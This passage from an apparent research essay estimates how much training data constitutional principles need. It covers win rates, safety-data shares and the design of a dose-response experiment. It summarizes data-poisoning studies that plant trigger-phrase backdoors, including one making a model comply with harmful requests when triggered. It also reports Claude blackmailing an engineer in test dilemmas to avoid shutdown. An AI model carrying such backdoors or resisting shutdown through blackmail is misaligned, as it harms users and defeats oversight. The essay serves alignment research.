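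Both copies then answered 300 new prompts. Another Llama model compared each answer with the original model's answer under each of the 58 principles, so a win rate of 50 percent means no change. The paper prints the rates for the ten highest and ten lowest principles, and nine of those 20 were in the subset. Averaging them gives:

| Principles | Conversations labeled under each | Win rate, trained on 58 | Win rate, trained on 15 |
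| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 kept in the subset | 194, then 749 | 44.6% | 45.9% |
| 11 dropped from it | 194, then 0 | 44.3% | 44.2% |

Quadrupling a principle's labels raised its win rate by 1.3 points, and removing them all lowered it by 0.1. With 300 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 2.9 points, so both changes could easily be chance. The ten highest win rates all rose a little in the second copy, and eight of the ten lowest fell, whether or not the principles were in the subset. The second copy seems to have moved a bit further in the same general direction as the first, with little learning specific to any one principle.

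This is weak evidence that dose doesn't matter, though. Red-team prompts probably made many of those 749 labels uninformative. The researchers also chose the 15 principles to represent the rest, so principles similar to most of the dropped ones probably stayed in.

Win rates for single principles range from 63 percent for being less aggressive to 23 percent for a principle about ethical sensitivity. The average over all 58 is below 46 percent for both copies, so the judge usually preferred the original model's answers under the principles used in training. Yet both copies resisted jailbreaks better than the original, scoring 0.58 and 0.68 compared with 0.45. The researchers note that the models did well on principles about avoiding something and badly on abstract, positive ones, such as putting humanity first.

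I'm wary of that pattern because caution about medical advice has the second-highest win rate, at 62 percent, even though few red-team prompts are likely to have called for it.

The judge had to pick a winner on all 300 prompts, whether or not the principle applied. If a principle is relevant to 15 of them, training could raise the win rate on those 15 from 50 to 90 percent and raise the overall win rate by only 2 percentage points.

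### The same constitution on different prompts

Among AI feedback studies, Kundu and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the prompts themselves. They trained two preference models using nine wordings of their general principle, to do what is best for humanity. The first was trained on the questions about power-seeking and the four other traits. The second was trained on 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits, so each of the five probably made up a smaller share. Both models did reasonably well on nine tests related to the five traits, but the second was better at identifying ordinary harmful answers, which neither set of questions targeted.

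A later stage of the same work tests a preference model trained on almost no relevant comparisons against one trained on many. The researchers trained one model on the 97,706 trait comparisons and an equal number of human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained the other with ordinary harmlessness comparisons in place of the trait ones. They then used each model's scores for reinforcement learning on the same prompts, a quarter of which were about the traits. The chat model trained with the first model's scores largely stopped expressing the traits, while the one trained with the second model's scores improved somewhat but still often expressed them. Relevant prompts in the reinforcement learning step evidently have little effect if the preference model has never learned from relevant comparisons.

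The two arms also had different constitutions, so the gap isn't purely an effect of dose. And the researchers scored the answers with a preference model they had trained on the same five traits.

### Five percent safety data

Two earlier papers on supervised training found that a small amount of data could change a model's behavior. PALMS (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 on a small set of answers written to reflect chosen values, and Safety-Tuned LLaMAs (2023) mixed a small number of safety examples into ordinary instruction data.

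Minder and colleagues varied the number of safety prompts more systematically, changing their share of 300,000 fine-tuning conversations from 0 to 60 percent and removing ordinary prompts to keep the total fixed. Jailbreaks succeeded far less often once the data included any safety prompts, but raising the share beyond 5 percent, or 15,000 conversations, reduced their success only modestly further. The share made little difference to results on multiple-choice questions about the constitution.

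The researchers conclude that pretraining mostly determines how well the models follow the constitution. That fits their other results, but the design of the fine-tuning data may also have contributed. Answers to the ordinary prompts also contained comments based on the constitution, so a model with no safety prompts was still trained on many examples of the constitution's values. The experiment varied one category of prompt, while the constitution as a whole stayed relevant throughout.

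In a separate test, they did reduce single principles to zero by removing every fine-tuning example that cited one of five articles of the constitution. They then checked whether the model still cited that article on prompts that called for it. A model with ordinary pretraining never did, but one whose pretraining data included comments citing the article kept 21 percent of its usual citation rate on average. Counting only the fine-tuning data would have put the article's rate at zero for both models. Citing an article by number is also a much narrower skill than following it, since a model could easily behave well without knowing the number.

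A small number of examples can also preserve behavior that a model has already learned. When the researchers trained finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. When they mixed in 3,000 safety examples, the rate stayed at about 2 percent. The earlier gains leveled off at five times as many examples (15,000 conversations), but preserving a behavior is presumably easier than teaching it.

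Timing made a large difference even when models were trained on the same comments in the same amount. Some models saw the comments throughout pretraining, and others saw them only near the end. In moral dilemmas involving AI, the larger model that saw them throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the larger model that saw them late. The gap was about 4 points for the smaller models, which also had less pretraining.

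### Does the number of examples matter, or their share?

Doubling the prompt set by adding unrelated prompts does no harm if a principle must be relevant to a fixed number of comparisons, but it halves the principle's effect if the principle must be relevant to a fixed share of them.

Research on data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in training data, suggests that the number of examples matters more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250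 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest's.

Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution. The fine-tuning experiments avoid this problem by keeping the model the same. Souly and colleagues taught a Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increased the unrelated data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of planted examples still determined success, and the extra data hardly mattered. All of these experiments used supervised training or pretraining. An earlier fine-tuning study, *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), reported that larger models needed more planted examples, so the number needed may not stay constant for every behavior.

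A trigger phrase is unusually easy to learn because it appears nowhere else and nothing in the clean data contradicts it. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behavior needs more examples. Their fine-tuning design also limits what the result shows about constitutions. They matched every planted example with a refusal of a harmful request that had no trigger, so the balance among the examples about harmful requests stayed at one to one as they added unrelated data. The result shows that unrelated data doesn't weaken what the model learns, but not what happens when the share of similar examples teaching the opposite behavior changes. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* varied the proportion of such counterexamples. They helped keep the planted behavior from appearing at the wrong times, but they could also lower the attack's success rate.

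Principles in a constitution often conflict on similar prompts. Suppose the judge favors the more accessible answer in 300 comparisons and a shorter but less accessible answer in 100 similar ones. A preference model that can't tell the two kinds of comparison apart will learn to predict a 75 percent chance that the more accessible answer wins. With 3,000 and 1,000 comparisons, it would learn the same 75 percent, only more reliably. If the developer instead adds 800 comparisons in which the judge favors the shorter answer to the original 400, the figure falls to 25 percent, even though the 300 comparisons favoring accessibility are still there.

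So a developer probably needs to track both the number of informative comparisons for a principle and its share among comparisons on similar prompts. The activation rate, which measures the principle's share of the whole prompt set, seems less important. The overall mixture can still matter. Too much harmlessness data made the first models trained on the public and Standard constitutions apologize in reply to "hey".

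The order of the data may matter too. Souly and colleagues found that more planted examples were needed to teach a behavior when each training step contained many of them, possibly because learning the behavior takes a certain number of separate steps. Further training on clean data then slowly weakened the behavior. Both results suggest spreading a rare principle's prompts across the whole run.

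### The model's starting behavior

The number of relevant prompts that a principle needs also depends on how often the model already follows it. In supervised training, every example can show the right behavior. In AI feedback training, one of the model's own two answers has to show it and the other has to fall short. If each answer follows the principle with probability $c$, independently of the other, then the probability that exactly one does is

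$$d = 2c(1-c)$$

This is 50 percent when the model follows the principle half the time, but it falls quickly toward either extreme. To get 300 informative comparisons, assuming that the judge always sees the principle, a developer would need:

| How often the model follows the principle | Pairs that differ | Relevant prompts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 600 |
| 20% or 80% | 32% | about 940 |
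| 5% or 95% | 9.5% | about 3,200 |
| 1% or 99% | 2% | about 15,200 |

A shortage of informative pairs matters little if the model already follows the principle 99 percent of the time, because there is almost nothing left to teach. It is a serious problem if the model follows the principle only 1 percent of the time, and a few hundred supervised examples might then help more than thousands of extra prompts. This is also why the 15,000 conversations in Minder and colleagues' experiment can't be converted into a number of prompts for AI feedback.

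### When training carries over

A model can start following a principle that was never relevant in its training. Kundu and colleagues trained a preference model for humanity's good without any ordinary harmlessness comparisons. They then trained a chat model on its scores and on helpfulness data, and crowdworkers judged that model nearly as harmless as one trained on the 2022 principles. The chat model apparently needed almost no harmlessness comparisons to follow those principles.

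But the same approach worked less well for the trait of insisting on its own identity as an AI. The preference models trained for humanity's good picked the harmless answer only about 60 percent of the time on this trait, which the researchers suggest is less connected to what is good for humanity. With the training data held fixed, the general constitution also seemed to work only for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, and not for one with 52 billion, so a threshold measured on one model might be wrong for another.

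*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most striking case against a fixed rate. The researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after supervised fine-tuning on different data.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior in tests |
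| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with the AI also discussing its values | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data needed about a twenty-eighth as many tokens as the larger set of dilemmas, and it generalized better. In separate automated audits, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehavior. If the activation rate counted only conversations in which the AI itself faces a dilemma, the advice data would have a rate of zero, even though it was the most effective dataset.

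The quality of the answers mattered a lot. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent instead of 1 percent, even though the prompts were just as relevant. Using a preference model to select answers to the similar dilemmas worked worse than the simple filter behind the 15 percent result. The researchers think the preference model was poor at judging behavior in such situations. A developer using AI feedback could have the same problem with a judge, and raising the activation rate would not fix it.

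Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is much less optimistic about how well training generalizes. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December, Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and reported the best, and their own training on similar dilemmas generalized poorly.

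OpenAI has had less success with a related method. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, its researchers trained a model on documents about AI between pretraining and the final stages of training. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect mostly disappeared after reasoning training. In more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI and misaligned AI scored about the same. At Anthropic, by contrast, the benefits of documents about the constitution survived reinforcement learning, perhaps because that later training also rewarded harmless behavior.

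For a single principle, changing answers to familiar prompts could take far less relevant training data than changing answers in an unfamiliar setting. Some kinds of data might not change answers in the unfamiliar setting, no matter how much is used.

### How many test prompts does it take to see a change?

Suppose a model follows a principle on 60 percent of relevant prompts before training and on 70 percent afterward. The number of test prompts needed per model to detect a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ is approximately

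$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. Here the result is $7.84 \times 0.45 / 0.01$, or about 350 prompts. Smaller changes need many more:

| Change in compliance | Test prompts per model |
| --- | --- |
| 60% to 80% | about 80 |
| 60% to 70% | about 350 |
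| 60% to 65% | about 1,470 |
| 60% to 62% | about 9,300 |

Testing one principle takes about 350 prompts, and the principle has to be relevant to all of them. If it is relevant to 0.5 percent of ordinary messages, finding 350 relevant ones means searching through 70,000, so it's easier to write prompts for the test. Testing 75 principles takes about 26,000 prompts. A Bonferroni correction for 75 tests raises the number per principle from 350 to about 810.

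Errors by the judge make a change look smaller. If a judge recognizes both compliance and noncompliance correctly 90 percent of the time, a rise in compliance from 60 to 70 percent is measured as a rise from 58 to 66 percent, and detecting it takes about 570 prompts. Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number needed. If the second model improves on 15 percent of the prompts and gets worse on 5 percent, about 150 shared prompts are enough.

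### A dose-response experiment

A direct test would train models on prompt sets that differ only in how often one principle is relevant. Each set could have 100,000 comparisons, with the developer replacing unrelated prompts by relevant ones to reach each dose. The constitution would stay the same throughout, including at a dose of zero. If the two answers differ in 30 percent of relevant cases and the judge always follows the principle, the product formula for training signal gives these numbers of informative comparisons:

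| Activation rate | Relevant prompts | Informative, if the judge always sees the principle | Informative, if it sees one of 50 at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 30 | 0.6 |
| 0.3% | 300 | 90 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 300 | 6 |
| 3% | 3,000 | 900 | 18 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 3,000 | 60 |

If principles are drawn at random, even the highest dose gives only 60 informative comparisons. If behavior then doesn't change, the reason might only be that the judge was rarely given the principle. In the main experiment, the judge should therefore be given the principle on every relevant prompt.

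The zero dose, meaning a training set with no prompts relevant to the principle, takes some care to create because the labeler can miss relevant prompts. If the principle is naturally relevant to 0.5 percent of 100,000 prompts and the labeler finds 90 percent of those, removing the flagged prompts still leaves about 50 relevant ones. People should check a sample of the remaining prompts, or the developer should choose a principle that is rarely relevant by chance.

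Each dose needs several training runs, because two runs on the same data can produce different models. If compliance varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, then with one run per dose and 350 test prompts, the standard error of the difference between two doses is about 8 points, too large to detect a 10-point rise reliably. With five runs per dose, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, and the chance of detecting the rise is roughly 80 percent, or slightly less because five runs give only a rough estimate of the variation.

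Testing one principle at six doses, with five runs of each, takes 30 models. Testing six principles separately would take 180, but the developer can test all six with 30 models by rotating the doses. In the first model, honesty gets the 0 percent dose, privacy 0.1 percent, accessibility 0.3 percent and so on. In each later model, every principle moves up one dose, and the one at the highest dose returns to 0 percent. Six models cover every dose of every principle, and 30 models give five runs of each. This works only if the principles seldom apply to the same prompts, because otherwise a high dose of one would raise the dose of another. It would be useful to include principles that the starting model follows rarely, about half the time, and nearly always.

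The test prompts should come from different writers or templates than the training prompts. Some should resemble the training prompts, and others should test the principle in a new setting, such as a task with tools instead of a chat. The developer should also test the preference models on new response pairs. If a preference model favors accessible answers but the chat model doesn't write them, the problem lies in reinforcement learning, and adding comparisons where the principle is relevant may not help.

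If $m$ is the number of informative comparisons, a simple curve to fit to the results is

$$\text{compliance}(m) = c_0 + (c_{\max}-c_0)\,\frac{m}{m+m_{50}}$$

where $c_0$ is compliance at a dose of zero, $c_{\max}$ is the level at which it flattens out, and $m_{50}$ is the number of comparisons that produces half the gain. If $m_{50}$ were 200, the 1 percent dose would achieve 60 percent of the possible gain and the 10 percent dose 94 percent. Comparing $m_{50}$ across principles would show whether any common threshold is plausible.

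Because the total number of comparisons is fixed, the number of relevant prompts and their share rise together. An extra set of 10,000 comparisons with a 3 percent rate would help separate them, because it has the same 300 relevant prompts as the full set at 0.3 percent. If the two sets produce similar compliance, the number matters more than the share. A further set could keep the 300 prompts and add comparisons that favor the opposite behavior on similar prompts.

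Using small models would cost less, but the results might not hold for large ones, as the jump between 52 and 175 billion parameters suggests. Repeating the 0, 1 and 10 percent doses on a much larger model would show whether $m_{50}$ changes with model size.
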